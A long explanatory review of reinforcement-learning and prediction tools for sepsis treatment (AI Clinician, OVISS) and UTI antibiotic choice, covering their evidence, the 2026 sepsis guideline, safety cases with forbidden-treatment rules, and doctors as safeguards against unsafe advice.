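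Grouping patients into states was meant to provide enough cases in each, but it also discards detail. With 750 states and 25 possible doses, there are 18,750 combinations. The 13,666 patients used for training supplied about 197,000 time steps, or about ten per combination on average, and far fewer for uncommon ones. Using more states would have made the patients within each state more alike but left even fewer cases per state. The model also assumes that a patient's history doesn't matter once the current state is known, so someone who has just become unstable gets the same advice as someone who has been in the same state for a day despite treatment.

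In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step, but the model receives only the average pressure, the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues concede that the steps are "quite coarse" and describe them as an initial compromise with the available data. The dose categories are coarse too. SCCM's guideline suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kg. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level covers everything above 530 ml in four hours and is translated into a single typical dose, so the system can't distinguish a moderate infusion from the amount the guideline suggests.

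Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to pursue short-term goals as well as survival, such as avoiding low blood pressure. A reward given only at the end provides one piece of information about a stay with 14 decisions, which makes it hard to work out which ones mattered. Komorowski and colleagues defended their choice by citing trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but didn't improve survival, or made it worse. Patients care about surviving, so a system that learns to correct the monitor readings could be worse than one that learns slowly from deaths. This is a good argument for making survival the goal, but it doesn't make the estimates less noisy.

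The critics also worried about specific recommendations, particularly giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that a low dose might spare such patients harmful amounts of fluid, and cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment controlled shock more often. They acknowledged that the first model may have learned some incorrect decisions, and said the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients. Their 2018 paper had called for prospective trials.

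### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, which works through a different mechanism. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used a learning method similar to the AI Clinician's to decide only when to add vasopressin. It used hourly steps instead of four-hour ones and had only two actions, to start vasopressin or to wait.

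They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. All were already receiving norepinephrine. In the outside hospitals, the learned rule differed from practice as follows:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
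| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

The rule would therefore give vasopressin to more than half of all patients who never received it. The guideline in force suggested adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min, so the rule typically starts vasopressin below that range. The range has a weak basis. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* that it came from expert practice, not randomised trials.

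When doctors' actions matched the rule in a given hour, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Patients were also less likely to need dialysis or similar kidney support. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, did worse than the doctors. Importance weighting also favoured the learned rule, but the estimate for the 628 California patients was almost uninformative because its interval ran from −48 to 129.

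The vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues is better than the AI Clinician study because it covers one decision, uses shorter time steps and checks for hidden bias. But its evidence about treatment is still observational. It compares patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule would have with patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely, as the researchers suggest.

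They estimated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. With death this common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly √0.81 = 0.9. Written as a ratio above 1, this is 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the required strength, called the E-value, is

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A factor that made matching the rule 1.46 times as likely and improved survival by a similar ratio would be enough. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly have an effect of this size.

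The association also depended on the analysts' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, or weighted every part of the reward equally. After they added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics for patients in Pennsylvania, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. These results don't show that the rule is wrong, but an effect large enough to change practice should be less sensitive to such changes.

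The reward also raises doubt because, unlike the AI Clinician's, it combined death with lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), blood pressure, the organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a reward that favours lower norepinephrine doses will favour vasopressin even if no additional patient survives. Trials suggest this could happen. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, the two large vasopressin trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that the drug reduces the need for norepinephrine but did not find lower overall mortality.

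VASST, a trial of 778 patients, offers some support for the rule's preference for early treatment. Among less severely ill patients, 35.8% of those who received vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those who received norepinephrine alone. But the difference in treatment effect between the severity groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.10), and later trials often fail to confirm subgroup results like this. Zhang and colleagues note that no later trial has confirmed this one.

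Zhang and colleagues also analysed two of the databases from OVISS with a different method. They compared patients who received vasopressin in addition to norepinephrine within three hours of the onset of shock with those who received norepinephrine alone. In the database that supplied most of the patients, crude mortality was 53.8% with vasopressin and 38.1% without it. After adjustment, the difference shrank to 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The large adjustment shows that the vasopressin patients were much sicker. A different analysis of the same records can therefore give a much less encouraging result on a closely related question. This doesn't contradict OVISS, because a rule that picks the right moment for each patient could help even if early vasopressin has no average effect.

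Secondary reports have sometimes overstated what OVISS did. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes it as a prospective validation study in real intensive care units, but Kalimouttou and colleagues state that they used existing data. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

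### What the 2026 guideline rests on

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, run by the American and European intensive care societies, revised its international guideline in 2026. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, explain that the panel of 69 reached its 129 statements by grading the certainty of the evidence, weighing benefits against harms, costs and patients' preferences, and then voting, with 80% agreement required. The panel writes "we recommend" where nearly all patients should receive the treatment and "we suggest" where the choice may depend on the patient or on available resources. Prescott and colleagues consider suggestions less suitable for measuring hospitals' performance.

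Much of the guidance on the AI Clinician's two treatments belongs to the weaker class:

| Decision | Guideline in 2026 | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 ml/kg of fluid in the first three hours | Suggests | Low |
| More or less fluid after that, if circulation is still poor | Suggests either | Low |
| Initial target of 65 mmHg for MAP, over higher targets | Recommends | Moderate |
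| Target of 60–65 mmHg from the age of 65 | Suggests | Low |
| Norepinephrine before vasopressin | Suggests | Low |
| Adding vasopressin as norepinephrine doses rise | Suggests | Moderate |
| No starch solutions as fluid | Recommends | High |

The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid does not contradict the guideline once a patient has had the first 30 ml/kg. The guideline panel pooled four randomised trials with 3,320 patients and found the same mortality with restrictive and liberal fluids (risk ratio 1.00, interval 0.91 to 1.10). This makes the large benefit estimated for the AI Clinician less believable, although the trials tested one strategy for everyone, whereas the system varies the dose by patient.

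Some revisions moved the guideline closer to positions the two systems' developers had taken. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues had argued that the best blood pressure was uncertain and that patients probably needed individual targets, and the guideline now suggests a lower range for older patients. Guideline Central (2026) lists the preference for norepinephrine over vasopressin as downgraded from a recommendation to a suggestion. The advice to add vasopressin now refers to "escalating doses" of norepinephrine and gives no number. These changes reduce the conflict with the learned rules, but they are not an endorsement of either system.

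Where evidence is lacking, the guideline sometimes reports what panel members do themselves. ICU Management & Practice (2026) quotes one such statement, that 85.1% of the panel add vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are rising, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min. Prescott and colleagues stress that these statements are not guidance. Comparing OVISS's median of 0.20 with the panel's 0.3 therefore means comparing the learned rule with expert habit. The rule can't contradict trial evidence on the exact dose, because there is none.

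### When a learned rule should override a guideline

The stronger the evidence behind a guideline's recommendation, the more evidence a learned rule needs to depart from it. A favourable estimate from records doesn't justify following a system that recommends starch solutions, because the guideline's advice against them rests on high-certainty evidence. Where the guideline accepts either option, as with fluids after the first 30 ml/kg, a learned rule that chooses between them doesn't contradict it, so a hospital could reasonably use one on weaker evidence if it monitors the results. The hard cases are those where the guideline makes a suggestion based on low- or moderate-certainty evidence and the rule would depart from it for many patients.

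For those cases, the evidence should come from a randomised trial of the rule itself. Showing that vasopressin helps on average would not be enough, because the claim is that the rule chooses the right time for each patient. A trial of the rule is feasible. In the outside hospitals of OVISS, 40.6% of patients died. If following the rule reduced the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35.6%, and a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times the size of VASST but slightly smaller than the four pooled fluid trials. If the true reduction were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many patients.

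Researchers could make the trial more efficient by randomising patients only when the rule and the guideline disagree, since patients who would receive the same treatment either way add nothing to the comparison. This design would also show in which kinds of disagreement following the rule leads to better outcomes. A favourable average could otherwise hide harm to some patients, such as those with normal blood pressure.

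Before a trial, developers can test their method on questions with known answers. For example, trials with 3,320 patients found no difference in survival with restrictive fluids. If importance weighting applied to old records suggested that restrictive fluids save many lives, developers would have reason to distrust its other estimates. The apparent success of giving no drugs was a similar warning. Passing such a test would not prove that a new rule works, but it would help developers decide which rules to test in a trial.

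*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 simulated patient scenarios and the AI Clinician's suggested doses to measure how advice changes what doctors prescribe. A more recent experiment with simulated cases, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), scored critical care physicians' choices on a grid of possible treatments that experts had rated. The highest-rated treatment counted as the best choice, so expert judgement was again the reference standard, even though learning from outcomes was meant to avoid relying on it.

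According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in clinical settings before expanding it nationally. If a hospital simply switches the model on, a later fall in deaths could come from the new rule, from closer attention to patients in shock, or from a change in who is admitted. If the researchers randomly choose which patients or hospitals get the rule first, the rollout could supply the missing evidence on whether the rule reduces deaths.

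## A safety case for the AI Clinician: stating what it must not do

Intensive care doctors who disagree about the best dose of a vasopressor may still agree that certain doses are dangerous. The original AI Clinician learned only from whether patients survived. Safety engineers from the University of York reviewed it and found no rule that would stop it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. In the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of the system's developers compare recommending such a dose to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Preventing this makes the car safer, though not safe in every situation.

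Listing forbidden treatments is easier than stating best practice, because it doesn't require working out which treatment saves the most lives. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and show that the system follows it.

### From hazard to requirement to evidence

Engineers set out this kind of evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the UK, safety cases are mandatory in defence, nuclear power and railways. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, also require one for health software in England, but both assume that people programmed the software's behaviour.

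AMLAS adapts the safety case to learned components. Engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could harm someone if nobody controls it. They ask how the component could contribute to the hazard, write a safety requirement to prevent this, and translate the requirement into a measurable one. In one of the guidance's examples, a driverless car must locate pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Later stages cover the training data, training, verification and deployment, and each adds evidence to the argument. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, the whole process produces 34 items of evidence.

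AMLAS does not set the level of safety a system must reach. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking that level from an existing system, an existing standard, or the views of experts and users. For cancer screening, they would consider human experts' performance when setting acceptable error rates. They also explicitly assume that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct. A developer could therefore follow every stage and produce a well-argued safety case based on the wrong requirement, although a reviewer could at least see which requirement the developer had chosen.

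Manufacturers don't always connect their tests to hazards. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) consulted two companies, one that makes software for breast screening and one that makes software to find patients likely to need unplanned care. Both judged safety mostly by performance measures, such as an AUROC above 0.80, and did not explicitly trace those measures to hazards in the wider system.

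NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a model can score well overall and still miss rare forms of a disease. It asks manufacturers to involve health professionals in finding hazards. It also tells manufacturers not to assume that records are unbiased just because they come from the clinical pathway where the software will run.

### Sudden changes of dose

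*Artificial intelligence in health care*, by Habli, Lawton and Porter, describes one hazard of the AI Clinician. The system ignores a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which doctors normally change gradually. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a sharp reduction can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can raise blood pressure too much or disturb the heart's rhythm.

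Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for this hazard in a similar model trained on records from the same Boston hospital. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the treatment process and asked what would happen if someone skipped each step or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors alone. They did not consider giving vasopressors too early, because researchers were still studying whether early treatment helps.

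The team found 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, from a kinked line to a doctor accepting bad advice from the model. Their main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They counted a change as large if it exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min, roughly the difference between no vasopressor and the highest dose level.

| Source of the doses | Patients with at least one large change, of 2,160 |
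|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The team modified the model in two ways. They gave it the change from the previous dose as an additional input, and they added a term to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

λ₂ × max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

V_change is the recommended dose minus the patient's previous dose, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and increases for larger changes.

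The modification removed more than three quarters of the large changes. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but the modified model's rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The requirement's wording, "close to", sets no limit, so another reviewer could reasonably disagree. Documented care is a sensible standard for this hazard because clinicians almost always avoid it. That isn't true of the hazards that the AI Clinician's developers chose a year later.

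### Four forbidden treatments

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They described scenarios where a patient receives far too little or far too much fluid or vasopressor. Clinicians refined these over several rounds, using the literature and the data available in the records.

The researchers then counted how often doctors had given each forbidden treatment in 984,269 data points from the Boston hospital. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg. CVP is measured in the large veins near the heart and used as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

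| Scenario | Patient's condition | Forbidden treatment | Data points with the condition | Forbidden treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

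Doctors already seem to follow the rule in Scenario B, but not the one in Scenario A, since they left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time. Festor and colleagues call the forbidden decisions "obviously" dangerous. Either care at a leading hospital was often dangerous, or Scenario A includes patients for whom waiting was acceptable.

There is evidence for the second explanation. Doctors were more likely to leave low pressure untreated when patients had less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, despite the attempt to exclude them. Other cases may be real failures caused by time pressure or a lack of resources, which the records don't show.

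The other scenarios have exceptions too. After one type of brain haemorrhage, doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high, which scenario B would count as unsafe. Scenario D may instead flag a bad habit among doctors, who often gave large volumes of fluid to patients producing little urine. Festor and colleagues say this practice may be harmful.

The thresholds are also open to dispute. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that no clear cut-off defines low or high blood pressure and that CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume. The limit of 55 is at least cautious, since the 2026 sepsis guideline suggests a target of 60 to 65 even for older patients. The researchers repeated their comparison at several blood pressure thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C. However,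 their statistical test treats every data point as independent. Successive decisions about one patient are closely related, so the P-values overstate the certainty of these differences.

### What retraining changed

To discourage the forbidden treatments, the researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a treatment in the training data matched one of the scenarios. They found this number by trial and error and then retrained the system.

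| | Unsafe choices | Share of data points | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Constrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The clinicians' total does not match the four scenario counts, which add up to 22,489. Decisions that fall under both A and C could explain at most 356 cases of the difference. The other 644 would have to fall under both B and D, meaning that patients with high pressure received very large doses of both treatments. That would be more than a fifth of the unsafe decisions in B. This is possible, but a gap of exactly 1,000 looks more like a typing error.

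Using the lower total, Festor and colleagues report that the original system made 6% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians and the constrained one 12% fewer. If the higher total is right, the reductions are about 11% and 16%. Whichever total is right, the penalty cut the system's unsafe choices by 1,150, or 5.7%.

A small penalty lowers the estimated value of a treatment that the system is supposed to avoid, but the system will still recommend that treatment if its value is still the highest. Suppose that leaving low blood pressure untreated has an estimated value of 60 and the best alternative has a value of 20. After a penalty of 30, the forbidden choice is still ahead by 30 to 20.

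Confounding by indication may create this kind of case, if doing nothing looks good only because doctors did nothing for the less ill patients. The penalty would then have to outweigh an apparent benefit that isn't real.

Developers could instead remove forbidden treatments from the options, which would reduce the count to zero. But the ban would also apply to the patient with a brain haemorrhage unless developers wrote an exception, and the exception would work only if the diagnosis was in the record. A ban therefore suits treatments whose legitimate uses are few and recognisable by software. A warning seems more appropriate where doctors often have a good reason to depart from the rule, as they may in scenario A.

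Festor and colleagues conclude that the constraints improved safety without substantially impairing performance. The estimated policy values support this only weakly. On the original reward scale of −100 to +100, a value of 0 for clinicians would mean that about half their patients died, whereas roughly 20% of such patients die within 90 days. Either the scale was different or the estimate is badly off, so the values can't be converted into survival rates.

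The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, they scored the constrained system with the penalties included. They also acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is too unreliable to show whether patients who received the forbidden treatments did worse. They counted the unsafe choices in the training data, so the results don't show how often the constrained system would make such choices for new patients.

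### What the list leaves open

At most 158,028 data points, or 16%, met the condition for any of the four scenarios. For the rest, the system could recommend any of its 25 dose combinations without breaking a rule. Even where a rule applies, most combinations remain available. Scenario B, for example, excludes only the highest of five vasopressor levels, which leaves 20 combinations. Two systems could therefore obey all four rules and still recommend different doses for almost every patient.

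More rules would make the AI Clinician safer. Festor and colleagues suggest adding one against rapidly infusing fluid into patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. The four scenarios also omit the sudden dose changes that Jia and colleagues studied, so the constrained AI Clinician could still recommend them.

However, rules can use only the data the system receives. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid that patients lose through the skin and breath, which the record can't capture. The system may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

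A complete safety case would have to show that the system gives suitable advice even where no rule applies. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring medical AI, describes this as the kind of argument the field is least equipped to make. In sepsis, part of the difficulty is that engineers can't fully specify a task on which clinicians only partly agree. Besides the disagreement among doctors, Habli and colleagues note that nurses adjust care minute by minute within a doctor's general plan and that ideas about the best treatment keep changing.

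Even a good safety case can become outdated, because clinicians may change how they work once they have the system. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising the case with data from actual use. NHS Digital asks the manufacturer and the hospital to agree in advance who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it.

### The doctor as the last safeguard

The AI Clinician only advises, so a doctor could reject a dangerous recommendation. Jia and colleagues therefore designed a workflow in which the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision.

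Habli and colleagues argue that this safeguard has a drawback. The system adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, and doctors don't protect patients if they accept its advice blindly. Doctors can refuse a recommendation, but they cannot control how the system reaches it and often cannot find out why the system made it. The engineers who built the system also lack full control and understanding of it, so nobody involved clearly meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility.

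Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well doctors work as a safeguard. In a simulated intensive care ward, 38 doctors each examined six patients, represented by a mannequin, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients by recommending extreme doses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes doctors who asked for a second opinion.

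These rates would produce many unnecessary stops if unsafe advice were rare. If 19 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, which is the constrained AI Clinician's rate, doctors would stop about 16 of them and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 safe ones. Doctors on real wards might do worse, because the simulation had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme. Colleagues can also weaken the safeguard. An experimenter playing the nurse tried to talk each doctor into accepting one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors gave in.

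*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations a routine part of NHS safety cases, but explaining the advice may not help much. In the simulation, researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors. When the system's advice was unsafe, the doctors looked at its screen more, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong.

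Expert judgement also defined "unsafe" in this experiment. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion study, reports that doctors from the investigators' own university research group agreed with 93% of the ratings in a pilot. The researchers accept that an unusual dose might be right for some patients, so a doctor who rejects every unusual suggestion will reject good ones along with dangerous ones.

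Advice can also be poor without being extreme. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care physicians worked through six complex cases with advice from an imperfect system. Those who saw a simple recommendation corrected many of the system's mistakes. They chose the best-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led them to it 31.8% of the time. A list of forbidden doses would not necessarily have prevented any of their remaining misses, because a treatment can be worse than the best one without being dangerous enough to ban.

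## Antibiotic choice: a learned risk inside a written rule

The AI Clinician's safety rules left most doses open because nobody could establish which of the permitted doses would save the most lives. Choosing an antibiotic for a urinary tract infection (UTI) is an easier problem. The doctor has to prescribe before knowing which drugs will work, but a laboratory usually finds out within three days by growing the bacteria from the patient's urine and testing them against several drugs, including drugs the patient never took.

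Developers can train a model to estimate the chance that a patient's bacteria resist each drug, and check its estimates against lab results. People still have to decide how large a risk of failure is acceptable and which drugs to hold in reserve, and they can write those decisions down.

### Test results for drugs the patient never took

The sepsis records contained outcomes only for the treatment each patient received. By contrast, when a woman with a UTI receives ciprofloxacin, the laboratory report also shows whether nitrofurantoin would have stopped her bacteria from growing. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) uses such reports to score any prescribing rule directly, without importance weighting.

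*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), a study of UTIs in Danish primary care, contrasts antibiotic prescribing with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge released that person, so a model can train only on the people judges released. A Danish doctor prescribes before the test result arrives, and the prescription doesn't affect the result. This also means that predicting resistance can't quickly cause it, whereas the survival predictions for radiotherapy could bring about the outcomes they predicted.

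The laboratory result is still only a substitute for the patient's outcome. *AMR-UTI*, the published dataset from two Boston hospitals (Oberst, Boominathan and colleagues, 2020), describes it as a "proxy" for the outcomes of other treatments. The label also depends on a written convention. The researchers used published cut-offs to sort the measurements into susceptible, intermediate and resistant, then counted intermediate results as resistant because clinicians generally do.

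A susceptible result doesn't show that the patient recovered or avoided side effects. The patient may not even have had an infection, since some people carry bacteria in their urine without being ill. The training data also leave out patients whose urine nobody cultured. Suppose doctors culture 200 of 1,000 women, mostly those with repeated infections, and 20% of those 200 have resistant bacteria, compared with 8% of the other 800. A model trained on the cultured women will overestimate the risk for the rest unless its inputs capture the difference between the groups. A rule with a 10% risk limit could then lead doctors to prescribe many of the other women a stronger drug they don't need.

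### From probabilities to a prescription

Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, built such a rule for uncomplicated UTIs. In the Boston data, these were UTIs in women aged 18 to 55 who were not pregnant, had no sign of kidney infection and had not had recent surgery. They trained their models on 10,053 women treated in 2007–2013 and tested them on 3,629 others treated in 2014–2016. Each woman had received exactly one of four drugs. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP-SMX) are first-line treatments under the guidelines, while ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line drugs called fluoroquinolones. Fluoroquinolones act on a broader range of bacteria, but they can damage tendons and nerves, and heavy use promotes resistance that makes later infections harder to treat.

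The inputs included the patient's earlier resistance results, previous antibiotics, other illnesses and recent local resistance rates. Oberst and colleagues left out resistance results from the past week and antibiotics from the past two days, so that the inputs would not reveal the current infection or the doctor's choice of treatment for it. The Epic Sepsis Model did not have this protection.

Boominathan and colleagues, from the same group, describe a rule for turning a set of probabilities into a prescription. The rule sets a minimum chance of success for each drug, discards the drugs that fall below it, and picks a first-line drug if one remains. If no drug passes, it still chooses a first-line drug. In these invented cases, the minimum is 90% for every drug.

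| Patient | Nitrofurantoin | TMP-SMX | Ciprofloxacin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 75% | 97% | Nitrofurantoin |
| B | 84% | 78% | 95% | Ciprofloxacin |
| C | 82% | 60% | 88% | A first-line drug |

A clinician can follow this reasoning and dispute any step of it. One weakness is that Patient C gets a first-line drug even though ciprofloxacin is more likely to work. The rule also treats two first-line drugs as equally good if both pass the threshold, even if one scores 91% and the other 99%.

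The researchers used a program to choose the minimum for each drug. It tried many combinations of minimums on patients held back from training and, for each cap on second-line prescriptions, kept the combination with the fewest ineffective treatments. People then choose only the cap. In *Algorithm reduces use of riskier antibiotics for UTIs*, Kanjilal described to MIT News a more direct version, in which doctors state the probability of failure they will accept. The article suggests 10% for a UTI and 1% for certain bloodstream infections, which are far more likely to kill.

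Boominathan and colleagues' second method puts the trade-off into one formula. It chooses the drug a with the highest value of

ω × f_a + (1 − ω) × (1 − C_a)

where f_a is the predicted chance that the drug works, C_a is 1 for a second-line drug and 0 for a first-line one, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on effectiveness. A second-line drug wins only if its chance of working exceeds that of the best first-line drug by more than (1 − ω)/ω. With ω = 0.88, a value the researchers used in one analysis, the margin is 14 percentage points, so preventing one ineffective treatment is worth about seven second-line prescriptions. With ω = 0.92, which they used in another, the margin is 9 points and the exchange rate is about 11 to one.

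The laboratory data don't determine ω. Boominathan and colleagues also tested a rule from earlier work that picks the drug with the lowest predicted resistance. It almost always chose second-line drugs, because fewer bacteria resist them. That would be right if only effectiveness in the current patient mattered, but much of the harm from overusing second-line drugs falls on future patients, whose infections are not in the label.

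### Clinicians, guidelines and a simpler rule

The algorithm chose a second-line antibiotic in 11% of cases, 67% less often than the Boston clinicians, and an ineffective drug in 9.8% of cases, 18% less often than they did. These figures come from CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

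In 1,157 cases, the clinician chose a second-line drug and the algorithm chose a first-line one. Kanjilal and colleagues report that the first-line drug would have worked in laboratory tests in 1,066 of these cases (92%). When clinicians chose an ineffective first-line drug, the algorithm chose an effective one 47% of the time.

Training a model to imitate the clinicians would have been a poor alternative. In 2007–2013 they prescribed TMP-SMX in 41.5% of cases, more often than any other drug, although 19.6% of the infections were resistant to it. Boominathan and colleagues kept the prescriptions out of training because they wanted to improve on them.

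However, most of the gain probably did not require a model, judging by the resistance rates that Boominathan and colleagues report for 2014–2016. If every patient had received nitrofurantoin, 11.0% of infections would have been resistant to the drug given; if every patient had received ciprofloxacin, 6.4% would have been.

| Rule | Ineffective treatment | Second-line drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' choices | 11.9% | 33.6% |
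| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Learned minimums, second-line drugs nearly eliminated | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Kanjilal and colleagues' algorithm | 9.8% | 11% |
| Learned minimums, second-line use near the clinicians' rate | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Ciprofloxacin for everyone | 6.4% | 100% |

Giving everyone nitrofurantoin results in fewer ineffective treatments and fewer second-line prescriptions than the clinicians' choices, and the learned rule that nearly eliminates second-line drugs is barely better than that. Kanjilal and colleagues' algorithm prevents 12 more ineffective treatments per 1,000 patients than nitrofurantoin for everyone, but it uses about 110 second-line prescriptions to do so. It is therefore preferable only if preventing one ineffective treatment justifies about nine second-line prescriptions.

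Some patients can't take nitrofurantoin, and following the simple rule of giving it to everyone would probably increase resistance to it. The clinicians may also have known about allergies or earlier bad reactions that justified some of the second-line prescriptions the comparison counts as avoidable.

The guideline of the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) is a more realistic comparison for the algorithm. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) states it as a rule: choose the first-line drug that the patient has neither taken nor shown resistance to in the past 90 days, and avoid TMP-SMX if local resistance to it is 20% or more. CIDRAP reports that following the guideline as well as possible would have led to ineffective treatment in 10.7% of cases, compared with 9.8% for the algorithm. The guideline already applies a written threshold to the local resistance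 rate. The algorithm replaces that rate with an estimate for each patient, which is a modest improvement in these data.

Boominathan and colleagues also let the algorithm defer to the doctor. In training, the reward for deferring was the reward for the doctor's choice plus a small bonus, so the algorithm learned to intervene mainly where doctors were likely to err. When it deferred in 45% of cases, it chose ineffective treatments in the remaining cases 2.0 percentage points less often than doctors did. When it deferred in 85%, the gap was 3.1 points. A hospital worried about excessive alerts could reasonably choose the second setting, because it interrupts doctors less often and helps more per interruption.

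All of these results come from past records at two hospitals in one city. The researchers told MIT News that only a randomised trial could prove the algorithm useful.

### The INSPIRE trials

A different team has run randomised trials of a similar idea in patients admitted to hospital. Doctors often start such patients on extended-spectrum antibiotics, which cover multidrug-resistant bacteria, and switch to a narrower drug if the culture shows that the patient didn't need them. Even a short course of extended-spectrum antibiotics can encourage resistant bacteria in the patient.

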